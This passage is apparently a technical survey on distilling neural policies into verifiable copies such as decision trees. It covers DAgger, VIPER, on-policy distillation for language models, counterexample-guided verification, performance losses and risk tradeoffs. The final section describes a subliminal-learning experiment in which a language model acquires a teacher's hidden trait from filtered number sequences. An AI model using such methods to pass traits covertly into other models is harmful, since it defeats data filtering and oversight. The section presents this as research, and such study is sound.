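A teacher that always keeps the pole nearly upright leaves no record of how to save one that is leaning badly. But if the teacher is a neural network, the developer can feed it that state and see which way it pushes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, does this for the states that the copy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

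1. Run the teacher, and record each state it visits and the action it takes there.
2. Train a copy on these records.
3. Run the copy and record the states it reaches, including any it reaches by mistake.
4. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to the records, and train a new copy on everything collected so far.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then keep the copy that does best in validation.

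The copy's actions determine where each run goes, and the teacher only supplies the right answers. The developer keeps the old records because each new copy visits slightly different states. Over the rounds, the collection of records grows to cover most of the states a copy is likely to visit.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A human expert gave the right steering for each image, and the copy was a linear formula that steered from a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. When they trained the copy on the expert's laps alone, the kart kept falling off the track. More laps didn't help, because they were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

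They also tried DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its records didn't show what to do right up against one, and a copy trained on them often got stuck there. DAgger's copies got stuck too at first, but they learned how to get free from the planner's answers. They still covered only about 3,000 units of a stage 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The copy probably could not have matched the planner however many questions the developers asked, because it saw only features of the image, while the planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly.

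### How much one mistake can cost

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the copies satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the run. The symbols mean the same as before, so u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher then takes over. But the error rate ε now counts disagreements in the copy's own states. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT.

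The proof compares the copy with a series of hybrids that follow the copy for some number of steps and then hand over to the teacher. Delaying the handover by one step replaces one of the teacher's actions with the copy's. This raises the cost by at most u if the two disagree in that state, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. T such delays turn a run controlled entirely by the teacher into one controlled entirely by the copy. The copy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states it visits, so the total increase is at most uTε.

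For a run of 200 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the bound for behaviour cloning was 400 points. DAgger's bound depends on u:

- If a wrong action costs at most 1 point, the copy loses at most 1 × 200 × 0.01 = 2 points.
- If a wrong action can cost all 200 points, the bound is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, the same as for cloning.

Queries therefore help most where mistakes can be undone. While the pole is nearly upright, a good controller can correct a wrong push within a few steps, so it is useful to ask the teacher what to do next. Once the pole has tipped too far for any push to save it, the teacher's answer doesn't help. In tasks where mistakes can't be undone, the copy has to avoid making them.

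The error rate also depends on what the copy can represent. The theorem's ε is the error of the best single copy on all the states collected. If every copy of the chosen type disagrees with the teacher in a tenth of those states, more rounds won't lower ε.

### How VIPER trains its trees

The bound of 400 assumes that every mistake could be among the worst. Suppose instead that 99% of the copy's mistakes lose 1 point and 1% lose 200. The average mistake then loses about 3 points, so with two mistakes per run the copy loses about 6 points. To benefit from this, the training method has to use information about which mistakes lose the most points.

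Q-DAgger, which Bastani and colleagues introduced along with VIPER, gets this information from the teacher's Q-function. It gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward if the teacher acts, and the minimum is over all actions a. The weight is what the worst action would cost. In cart-pole it is close to zero when the pole is upright and still, and large when one more wrong push would bring the pole down. The bound becomes J(teacher) + Tε, again plus a small term, where ε now averages the weighted errors. The factor u disappears from the formula because the weights already contain the costs.

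VIPER adapts this method to decision trees:

1. Run the teacher several times in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the records.
3. Draw a new training set from the records, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight. A state where a mistake could cost 50 points comes up 50 times as often as one where it could cost 1.
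4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The resampling in step 3 lets the developer use CART unchanged, because the most common examples have the most influence on the tree CART builds. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten games each.

Some teachers have no Q-function and only give a probability for each action. VIPER then uses the logarithm of that probability in place of the Q-value. If a cart-pole network pushes right with probability 0.98, the state's weight is log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. If the probability is 0.55, the weight is only 0.2. This weighting assumes that the network favors one action most strongly where the choice matters most, which may not be true of every network.

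The weights made the Pong trees much smaller. The table lists the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect and 0 means the two sides won the same number of points.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with plain DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues think this is because VIPER concentrates on critical states. Plain DAgger also uses queries to match the teacher in states where any action would do.

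A tree's size affects how long it takes to verify because the verifier has to consider the tree's end points. The smaller of the two perfect trees has 385 end points and the larger has 3,984. The robustness check solves a small optimization problem for each end point that has a different action, which is why it took more than ten times as long on the larger tree. The difference could be far greater in a closed-loop proof, where the tree acts again at every step. Over two steps, there are up to about 148,000 pairs of end points for the smaller tree and almost 16 million for the larger.

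The guarantee does not apply to VIPER, however, because the theorems assume a training method that reliably finds a nearly optimal copy for the records collected so far, and nobody has one for trees. VIPER uses CART instead, which works well in practice.

### When the copy cannot match its teacher

DAgger has a further problem when the copy is too simple to do what the teacher does. The teacher recommends the action that would be best if the teacher also chose every later action, but the copy will be choosing them. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short path along a narrow ledge or by a longer path on flat ground. A teacher with perfect balance will recommend the ledge whenever the developer asks, and a clumsy copy that follows this advice will fall.

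Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that queries can't solve this in general. They use a theorem by Jia and colleagues (2024) about choosing among C candidate policies, none of which is the teacher's. For a run of H steps, C can be as large as 2ᴴ. In the hardest tasks, finding a good candidate takes a number of queries or simulator trials proportional to C, even if each query returns the teacher's Q-value. With 20 steps, that could mean about a million queries.

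Real tasks are usually easier, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues look for a condition that makes them manageable. For any policy the copy might currently have, they compare how much reward the best possible change of action would add, on average over the states the teacher visits, with how much the best policy of the copy's type would add. They call the largest gap between the two, over all such policies and all plausible rewards, the *policy completeness error*. The loss due to misspecification is at most this error times the number of steps. With an error of 0.05 and 200 steps, the limit is 10 points. Doubling the length of the run would double this limit, but it would quadruple the corresponding term for behaviour cloning.

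Their algorithm reaches this bound without any new queries to the teacher. It learns a reward from the teacher's records, restarts the copy in chosen states in a simulator, and lets it practise from there. They find that the best states to restart from are those the best achievable copy would visit, which may differ from those the teacher visits. This suggests that a verified copy can gain more from practice than from further instruction when the teacher is far more capable.

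Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about queries. Their result requires that the copy's family of models can represent the teacher's Q-function, but not necessarily its policy. This can be a much weaker requirement than representing the policy. For example, if the teacher follows an intricate rule for choosing between two equally good pushes, a model has to reproduce that rule to copy the policy, but only has to give both pushes the same value to copy the Q-function.

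Their algorithm, OVI, learns what to do at the first step of a run, then the second, and so on. At each step it works like this:

1. Run the rules learned so far to reach the current step, and ask the teacher for its action in the states that come up.
2. Among all the candidate Q-functions, find the one under which the copy looks worst compared with the teacher.
3. Shift the copy towards the actions that this Q-function rates highly.
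4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy looks nearly as good as the teacher under every candidate.

The developer doesn't know which candidate is the teacher's real Q-function, but it is one of them, so a copy that does well under all of them does well under the real one.

Viano and colleagues also prove that a developer who has only the teacher's records can't get the same benefit. A copy that earns the teacher's reward through different actions will visit states the records don't cover. Without queries, the amount of data needed must in general grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the teacher's policy.

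In experiments on simple control tasks, the teacher was a network 64 neurons wide and the copies were the same width or narrower. With ten rounds of queries, OVI did better than behaviour cloning, DAgger and a method that learns Q-functions from records alone. Its lead was largest when the copy was much smaller than the teacher, which fits the finding by Foster and colleagues that queries help little when the copy can match the teacher exactly.

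It is less clear how much this helps someone who wants a proof. OVI learns a separate rule for every time step, so a 200-step controller could contain 200 rules to verify. A small decision tree may also be unable to represent the teacher's Q-function, because a tree's output changes in jumps and the Q-function often changes smoothly from state to state. The number of queries in the guarantee grows with the fifth power of the run's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of queries by 32. Nobody has yet combined the method with an easily checked kind of model.

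### On-policy distillation in language models

Developers of language models have adopted the same idea under the name *on-policy distillation*. Here the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In ordinary distillation, the copy learns from text the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own text, mistakes included. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the resulting errors compound over long tasks.

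In on-policy distillation, the copy writes the text and the teacher scores each token. A common score is

log p_teacher − log p_copy

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the token. If the copy wrote a word with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have written it with probability 0.01, the score is −3.9, and training makes the word less likely. The teacher doesn't write anything, which makes scoring fairly cheap. According to Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, the developers of Qwen3.5, MiMo-V2 and DeepSeek-V4 all used the technique.

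These copies are large networks themselves, and nobody has verified them. They matter here because work on them has produced far more evidence about querying a teacher than robotics has, particularly about whether the teacher's answers are good in states it would never have reached.

### Whether the teacher's guidance is reliable

DAgger's theory assumes the teacher's answers are correct in every state. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*. They study *agents*, models that work through a task over many turns using tools such as a search engine. They show that the gap between the training a copy gets and the training it ideally needs is at most the sum of two terms. The first grows as the training states become less like the states the copy visits, and the second is the teacher's average error in the training states.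 Training only on the copy's states removes the first term but may increase the second, and training on the teacher's states does the opposite.

Their method therefore goes back to recorded runs of the teacher. It picks a point in a run, has the copy write the next action, and has the teacher score it. It picks early points more often because the copy is less likely to have followed the same path later in a run. The resulting copies were about as good as those from ordinary on-policy distillation, and better at mathematics when the teacher was much stronger than the copy. Training was at least four times as fast per run and needed no tool calls. These results are indirect evidence about the teacher, since the new method also changes which steps get the most practice.

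Chen and colleagues tested the teacher's reliability more directly. They gave it two unfinished answers to the same problem, one by the copy and one by itself, and had it complete both. A separate model graded the results. By the end of training, the teacher did clearly worse on about 24% of problems when it continued the copy's answer than when it continued its own. The researchers reduced the effect by drawing the training text from a blend of the two models, and the larger of two copies raised its average score on mathematics tests from 28.5% to 35.4%.

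Two other papers describe how the teacher's guidance can go wrong. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, found that a teacher is often unsure how to continue a copy's text but becomes surer as it goes on writing in its own words. They add the teacher's continuations to the training data, but keep them short because long ones would lead back to states that the copy never reaches. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the two models can agree closely about the next token even after the copy's text has gone bad. The teacher then corrects very little, so the method cuts the text off at that point.

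Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, argue that unfamiliar states are only part of the explanation. If the teacher couldn't handle such states, it should fail when it acts in them. To test this, they had an untrained copy attempt tasks in three simulated environments and identified the turns, from the fifth onwards, where it differed most from the teacher. The teacher then continued the task to the end from each of these states, eight times per state.

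| Tasks | Copy finished | Teacher finished after taking over | Copy's failures that at least one takeover rescued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

The teacher did better than the copy in all three, so the copy could still learn from it. But most takeovers failed, including nine out of ten in the shopping tasks. When the same teacher started from the beginning, it finished 63% of household tasks and 34% of shopping tasks. Those were different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the copy's states were harder for the teacher. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings, because they compared the teacher with itself in better states, while Zhao and Yu compared it with the copy in the same states.

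Zhao and Yu attribute much of the problem to the teacher scoring one token at a time without seeing how the task ends. Taking one more look around is reasonable on its own, so the teacher does not penalize it, and the copy learns to keep looking until it runs out of turns. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the copy did this in about a third of household and science tasks and in over half of shopping tasks. When the teacher could see one of its own successful takeovers, it gave noticeably lower probabilities to the copy's hesitation and searching.

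They then trained the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing the takeover, and used it to train new copies. One copy's success rate rose from 66% to 82% on household tasks, from 35% to 56% on shopping and from 35% to 48% on science. Across twelve combinations of models and tasks, the method beat the best of three rival methods by an average of 12.8 percentage points, though each figure comes from a single training run. Gains this large suggest that unfamiliar states are not the whole problem.

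When VIPER has no Q-function, it relies on the teacher's action probabilities. These might not penalize a wasted turn, whereas a real Q-function would, because it counts future reward. A developer of a verified copy may therefore benefit from letting the teacher take over from a sample of the copy's states, to see whether following its advice makes progress on the task.

When a program can check the final answer, the developer can also use the result to filter the teacher's advice. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes a method that discards a run from the copy's training if the teacher's scores favour a wrong answer or count against a right one.

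### What queries cannot provide

Querying also requires running copies that still perform badly. Falling off a track in a game is harmless, but a half-trained controller could wreck a real robot or hurt someone, so developers need a simulator or a safe place to test. Ross and colleagues let the teacher choose some of the actions in early rounds, which reduces the number of bad states but doesn't eliminate them. A copy trained in a simulator may also reach states in the real world that the simulator never produced.

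Even with a perfect teacher and simulator, no number of sampled queries amounts to a proof. If a tree fails in one run out of 10,000, it has about an 8% chance of failing at least once in 800 games, the number that VIPER used to train its Atari Pong tree. After the same kind of training, the toy Pong tree still had a starting position from which it lost.

### Counterexamples as new queries

When a verifier finds such a failure, the developer can query the teacher for the action it would take in that state, add the answer to the records, retrain the copy and verify it again. DAgger finds useful states to query by running the copy, whereas a verifier can find failures that would almost never come up in a run.

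Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, built a system that does this. Their teacher is a conventional controller that plans many steps ahead every time it acts. It works well but takes a lot of computation and comes with no guarantee. One of their examples is a cart attached to a wall by a spring, with a weighted arm inside that the controller can swing to bring the cart to rest. The system tries to find a function V, a variant of a Lyapunov function, whose value some allowed action can always reduce until the cart is at rest. A simple controller can then pick such an action at every moment.

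1. Write V as a weighted sum of simple terms. The cart has four state variables, which give ten terms, such as x₁² and x₁x₂.
2. Choose ten weights that are consistent with all of the teacher's answers so far.
3. Ask the verifier for a state in which V fails, for example because no allowed action reduces it. If there is none, the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, ask the teacher what it would do in that state.
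5. Rule out all weights for which the teacher's action would not reduce V there, then return to step 2.

Each answer eliminates the current candidate, because no action, not even the teacher's, reduces it in that state. It also eliminates many others, because the condition on the weights is linear for a given state and action, so each answer removes part of the space of possible weights. If the learner chooses its candidates near the middle of the remaining space, each answer removes a large part of it, and the search ends after finitely many queries, either with a proof or with no candidates left.

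A wrong answer from the teacher also couldn't make the verifier accept a bad function V, because the verifier checks V against the equations of motion without relying on the teacher. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan don't try to handle wrong answers, though, and a wrong answer could make the search discard a good function and fail. The resulting controller needn't imitate the teacher closely. The proof still depends on the equations, which use a cubic formula to approximate a sine.

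Other systems use counterexamples without new queries to a teacher. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) describes a method that starts with an expert's demonstrations and looks for a policy that stays close to the expert and far from the counterexamples found so far. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), the developers train a neural controller without a teacher, along with a function that certifies its safety, and use a verifier called Marabou to look for violations. They add several points near each counterexample to the training data, so that the network learns to behave well throughout that neighbourhood, and repeat the process until Marabou finds no violations.

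Bastani and colleagues repaired their toy Pong tree by hand and left automatic repair to future work. The original network did not lose from the position where the tree lost, so its answers for the states in the tree's losing run would have been useful. But a few new records among thousands would barely affect a tree fitted by CART, so the developer would have to give them extra weight or add similar states. Retraining could also introduce a fault elsewhere. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan can guarantee that their search ends because each answer permanently narrows the options, but there is no such guarantee when CART rebuilds the tree in every round.

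The developer also has to rerun the verifier after each change. That took about five seconds for toy Pong, so dozens of rounds would be practical. For cart-pole over a full 200 steps, König and colleagues' verifier ran out of memory before it could prove any tree safe. A developer could still use the counterexamples the verifier finds, but would not know when to stop making changes.

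## How much performance is lost

In published results, decision-tree copies earn anywhere from the same reward as their teacher to less than half of it. The loss depends heavily on the size of the copy, the strength of the teacher and the task.

### Forty thousand copies

The largest comparison so far is *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, for which Hector Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 copies across 16 tasks. The original models came from a public collection of trained networks. About 35,000 of the copies were for eight classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for four simulated robots and 400 for four Atari games. The copies were linear rules, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of inputs, and very small neural networks. The trees came in five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes.

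Each task has its own scoring, so Kohler and colleagues put every copy on a scale from random play to the teacher:

relative score = (copy − random) / (teacher − random)

Expressing a tree's reward as a percentage of its teacher's can be misleading when rewards are negative. Ringer and Tokic compared teachers with trees on ten tasks. On the pendulum task, a teacher scored −174 and a tree scored −207, so the tree did worse even though its score is 119% of the teacher's.

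On classic control tasks, the copies almost always matched their teachers. On the robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best training method for each group (DAgger for the robots and Q-DAgger for Atari). These averages include copies that were unlikely to succeed, such as trees with four nodes, so a developer who kept only the best copy would lose less performance. The study does not show how well trees with thousands of nodes would have done.

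No type of copy was best on every task. Small networks tended to do best on classic control tasks, and trees tended to do best on Atari games. On the lunar lander task, copies could be made simpler up to a point without losing reward. In Pong, the most complicated copies failed, while simpler ones succeeded. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise.

None of the copies solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state consists of 180 numbers. Some fairly simple copies solved Pong, whose state has 20 numbers, and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose state has 17. To see what makes a task suitable for simple copies, the researchers trained a model to predict how complicated each task's good copies would be. The size of the state, or state dimension, accounted for 81% of the model's predictive power when they measured complexity by the time needed to compute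 an action, and 36% when they measured it by program length.

That result describes how complicated good copies are, not how much reward they lose. State dimension may not fully explain the failure on Seaquest, because Seaquest also has 18 possible actions, compared with six in Pong.

"Solved" is also a weaker standard than matching the teacher. Kohler and colleagues counted half-cheetah as solved at a reward of 3,000. Ringer and Tokic's tree earned 5,023 on that task, but its teacher earned 8,898.

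### Copies that are too big to check

Bastani and colleagues' VIPER tree came much closer to its teacher on half-cheetah. It scored 4,014, about 4% less than the 4,189 scored by the network it copied. But it had 9,757 nodes, whereas Ringer and Tokic had limited their tree to a size of 1,024 to save computing time. The smaller tree lost a larger share of its teacher's reward partly because its teacher was much stronger than VIPER's.

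A decision tree with more branches can usually match its teacher more closely. In the extreme case, it could have a separate leaf for every small region of the state space. It would then perform almost perfectly, but it would be no easier to verify than the network.

The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 end points, so there are about 116 billion possible sequences of end points over three time steps. A verifier wouldn't have to examine each one, but König and colleagues' verifier couldn't handle even cart-pole, which has four numbers in its state, over a full run. Half-cheetah has 17, and its equations of motion change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. Open-loop checks would still be practical, as they were for a Pong tree of nearly 8,000 nodes, but they don't establish that the robot stays upright.

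It makes sense to find out how large a copy the verifier can handle before measuring the loss. In Atari Pong, VIPER's perfect tree was six times the size of one that scored one point less, and a developer who could verify only the smaller tree might accept losing that point. Farooq and Iqbal faced a similar choice with their drones. Allowing 20 levels of questions instead of 15 increased each tree from about 1,800 questions to 4,200.

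A larger copy can match the original less closely than a smaller one. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a network that reconfigures a power grid. A decision tree with 199 nodes chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, had 190,628 nodes but matched the network in only 63.3%.

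### Results from 2026

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, use a different kind of copy. They place reference points in the state space and give each one a linear formula for the action. In any state, the copy uses the formula belonging to the nearest point. They train it as follows:

1. Record 100 runs of the teacher, and fit a single formula to all of them.
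2. Look at the states that lie far from their reference point. Use the teacher's Q-function to find those where the copy's action has the lowest value.
3. Group these states into clusters, and place a new reference point at the centre of each.
4. Fit the formulas again, and repeat until the number of points settles.

Step 2 directs new formulas to states where the copy seems to do badly. This guide is rough because a low value may mean that the state is bad whatever the copy does. VIPER's weights avoid this problem by comparing the best and worst actions in the same state. Even so, the method needed an average of only 56 formulas for the lunar lander, compared with 152 when new points were chosen at random. The random version scored slightly higher on that task but clearly lower on the bipedal walking robot.

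| Task | Copy | Teacher's reward | Copy's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain car | 6 formulas, Deproost and colleagues | 93.7 | 90.8 |
| Lunar lander (continuous actions) | 56 formulas, Deproost and colleagues | 161.8 | 154.8 |
| Bipedal walker | 117 formulas, Deproost and colleagues | 313.0 | 226.0 |
| Lunar lander (separate actions) | Tree, Ringer and Tokic | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | Tree, Ringer and Tokic | 355 | 355 |
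| Walker2d (simulated robot) | Tree, Ringer and Tokic | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The copies' bipedal walker results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 39, compared with 4 for the teacher. A developer could train many copies and keep the best. A solver could in principle check these copies, because the regions around the reference points have flat sides and the formulas are linear, but Deproost and colleagues report no proofs about them.

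On the lunar lander task, the performance lost varies widely between studies. Ringer and Tokic's tree beat its teacher, but the teacher was poor. The teacher scored 149, and Kohler and colleagues counted the task as solved only at 200. Marton and colleagues' distilled trees fell far short of a much stronger teacher.

Some trees have also matched or beaten their teachers in Atari games. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, copied networks trained with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) on the games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. For each pair of actions, their method searches for a state near the boundary between the two and records the network's action there. This produced only 36 training states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner. Three of the six trees slightly outscored their teachers, one in Ms.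 Pac-Man and two in Road Runner, and the other three scored lower.

Weak teachers may partly explain the surprising result that trees trained on so few examples could keep up with neural networks. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a follow-up that trains on every state the teacher visits, found that its A2C networks took the same action throughout both games, which any copy could match. It is unclear whether the A2C networks in the earlier study had the same fault.

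The follow-up also tested logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. The table gives each copy's reward as a percentage of its teacher's and omits the two trivial cases.

| Task and teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% |
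| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The trees did well in the games but worse on the lunar lander. The trees that Qian and colleagues print have only three levels, but the scores come from the larger full trees, so anyone planning to deploy such a copy would have to verify the full tree.

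### Fidelity and performance are separate measurements

In the last row of the table, the tree agreed with its teacher in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree earned less than a quarter as much reward as the regression. Qian and Zhao report a similar mismatch between fidelity and performance. One of their Ms. Pac-Man copies had a fidelity of 82.9% and played badly, while a Road Runner tree with a fidelity of 54.7% beat its teacher.

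One would expect this if a few critical states decide most of the reward. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, give the example of a financial trader. Prices barely move most of the time, so it hardly matters whether the trader buys, but most of the profit depends on a few moments when prices jump. They train linear copies to put extra weight on actions that the teacher's value estimates favour strongly.

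The test used a version of the pendulum task with 100 possible actions. Many of these apply almost the same force, so a copy can often choose a different action from the teacher without losing performance. The weighted copies had a higher average reward and less varied results than copies trained by imitation alone. In a mountain car task where small errors did little harm, imitation alone was good enough.

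By 2021, research on image classifiers had distinguished a copy's performance from its agreement with its teacher. Stanton and colleagues pointed out that a copy can outperform its teacher only by disagreeing with it sometimes. They also showed that models can agree without one imitating the other. Suppose three independently trained models are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, but the second and third must agree on at least 70% because both are usually right. To test whether a copy has learned from its teacher, Stanton and colleagues suggest training a second copy from an independent teacher and checking whether it agrees with the first teacher as often as the first copy does.

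In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained copies on different fractions of their teacher's training data. Distillation helped most when data were scarce. On one image dataset, it raised accuracy from 35% to 61% when copies had a tenth of the data, but only from 74% to 77% when they had all of it. The copies that gained most from distillation also tended to gain most in agreement with the teacher, although none matched it perfectly.

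Ramesh and colleagues found no overall link in their language models between how closely a copy agreed with its teacher and how well it performed. On one set of arithmetic problems, the copies that agreed most with their teachers tended to score lower. Copies that followed the teacher's reasoning more closely were not reliably better at mathematics either.

The image results suggest that fidelity is most informative when a copy has too few examples to learn the task well. A developer copying a policy can usually collect as many answers from the teacher as needed, so the copy is limited by what a small model can represent. Fidelity is then probably a weaker guide, and the developer should measure performance directly.

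*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one way to measure performance on a balancing task when a decision tree copies the original model, called the teacher. It reports the average reward over 50 runs and the share of runs in which the tree keeps the system balanced for 1,000 steps. It separately measures how closely the tree's forces match the teacher's, which could never be exact because the tree chooses from a fixed set of forces and the teacher from a continuous range.

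### What an average score hides

A copy can have a high average reward even if it sometimes fails badly. Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree averaged 488 out of 500, with a standard deviation of 59, while its teacher scored 500 in every run. A tree that dropped the pole after 200 steps in one run out of 25 and scored 500 in the rest would have almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation as theirs.

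Even a perfect score is weak evidence when there are few test runs. After 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. After 100 runs, the number Kohler and colleagues used for each final score, it could still be 3%. A proof can rule out such failures, so comparing average scores may understate the benefit of a verified copy.

Scores can also depend on information that the teacher never had. For the Atari games, Kohler and colleagues gave their copies a list of the objects on the screen instead of the image, much as Bastani and colleagues had done for Pong. Whoever deploys such a copy needs a system that finds the objects in a real image, and that system's mistakes will lower performance, a loss the published scores don't include. Bastani and colleagues consider object-based input reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most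 proofs require a model of the environment written in the same terms anyway.

In the two studies by Qian and Zhao, a neural network reduces four video frames to 16 numbers, which are the tree's input. The deployed system would still contain that network. A proof about the tree would cover the 16 numbers, whose meaning nobody knows. To prove anything about what happens on the screen, the proof would have to include the network.

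Finally, the published losses give little indication of how much a copy would lose on a larger or more realistic task, because researchers mostly test copies on tasks small enough to study. Many of the tasks above have fewer than 25 numbers in their state and a simulator that runs quickly. Dispoto and colleagues' trading copy learned to buy when there were more bids than offers at the best price and to sell when there were fewer, which was profitable in a simulation with no transaction costs.

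### Weighing lost reward against reduced risk

To compare a loss of performance with a reduction in risk, the developer has to put both in the same units. A simple formula for the net value of a run is

net value = R − p × H

where R is the average value of the work done, p is the probability of a serious accident and H is the cost of that accident. R must leave out the cost of accidents, or the formula would count it twice. The copy is the better choice if

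R(teacher) − R(copy) < (p(teacher) − p(copy)) × H

The left side is the performance lost and the right side is the harm avoided. The copy's accident probability isn't zero even after a successful proof, because the environment model may be wrong.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A warehouse robot delivers parcels worth €2 each, and a collision with a person costs the equivalent of €500,000. A neural network delivers 100 parcels per shift, and a verified tree delivers 92. The network had no collisions in 30,000 simulated shifts, so its true rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000 shifts. The developer estimates the tree's rate at 1 in 100,000, to allow for worn brakes and faulty sensors. Running the network under a monitor would deliver 99 parcels per shift with the same collision risk as the tree.

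| Option | Value of parcels | Expected cost of collisions | Net value per shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone, at the highest plausible rate | €200 | €50 | €150 |
| Verified tree | €184 | €5 | €179 |
| Network under a monitor | €198 | €5 | €193 |

The tree beats the unmonitored network by €29 per shift if the network is as dangerous as it could be given the test results. But if the network's true collision rate is 1 in 50,000 shifts, its expected collision cost falls to €10 and its net value rises to €190, which is more than the tree's. Their net values are equal at about 1 collision in 24,000 shifts. The developer would need about 71,000 shifts without a collision to be reasonably confident that the network is safer than that.

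The monitored network is the best of the three options in this example, and a developer who compared the tree only with the unmonitored network would miss it. The tree would be better if no reliable fallback existed, or if the monitor left an additional risk of more than about 1 collision in 36,000 shifts.

Anyone who objects to putting a price on injuries can instead set a maximum acceptable risk, reject every option that hasn't been shown to meet it, and choose the best performer from the rest. With a limit of 1 in 50,000, they would have to reject the unmonitored network even if its true rate were lower, because 30,000 shifts without a collision are too few to show that.

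## Whether the copy inherits the teacher's faults

Even a developer who distrusts the teacher has to train the copy on the teacher's answers, so the copy may learn any bad habit they contain. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found such a habit in neural networks trained to play Atari Pong. The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so a player can do well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The networks scored highly, but they failed even to catch the ball once the researchers hid the opponent.

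A tree that imitated one of these networks could pick up the same habit, because in an ordinary game both rules lead to much the same moves. But the habit would be easier to see in the tree. Delfosse and colleagues found it with agents that choose actions using a small decision tree distilled from a network. The tree's inputs are named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. They corrected the habit by removing the distance to the opponent's paddle from the inputs, so the tree had no information with which to follow that paddle, even if its teacher did.

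A developer who knows about a bad habit can also delete the examples that show it, but research on language models suggests that this doesn't always work.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from data that have nothing to do with that trait. They called this *subliminal learning*, and the journal *Nature* published the work in April 2026. The basic experiment goes like this:

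1. Take a language model, the *base model*, and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that refers to the trait or contains anything but numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh instance of the base model on the remaining sequences, which means training it a little further. This is the copy.
5. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal.
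6. As a control, repeat the process with a teacher that has no favourite animal. This shows how much the training on numbers changes the answers by itself.

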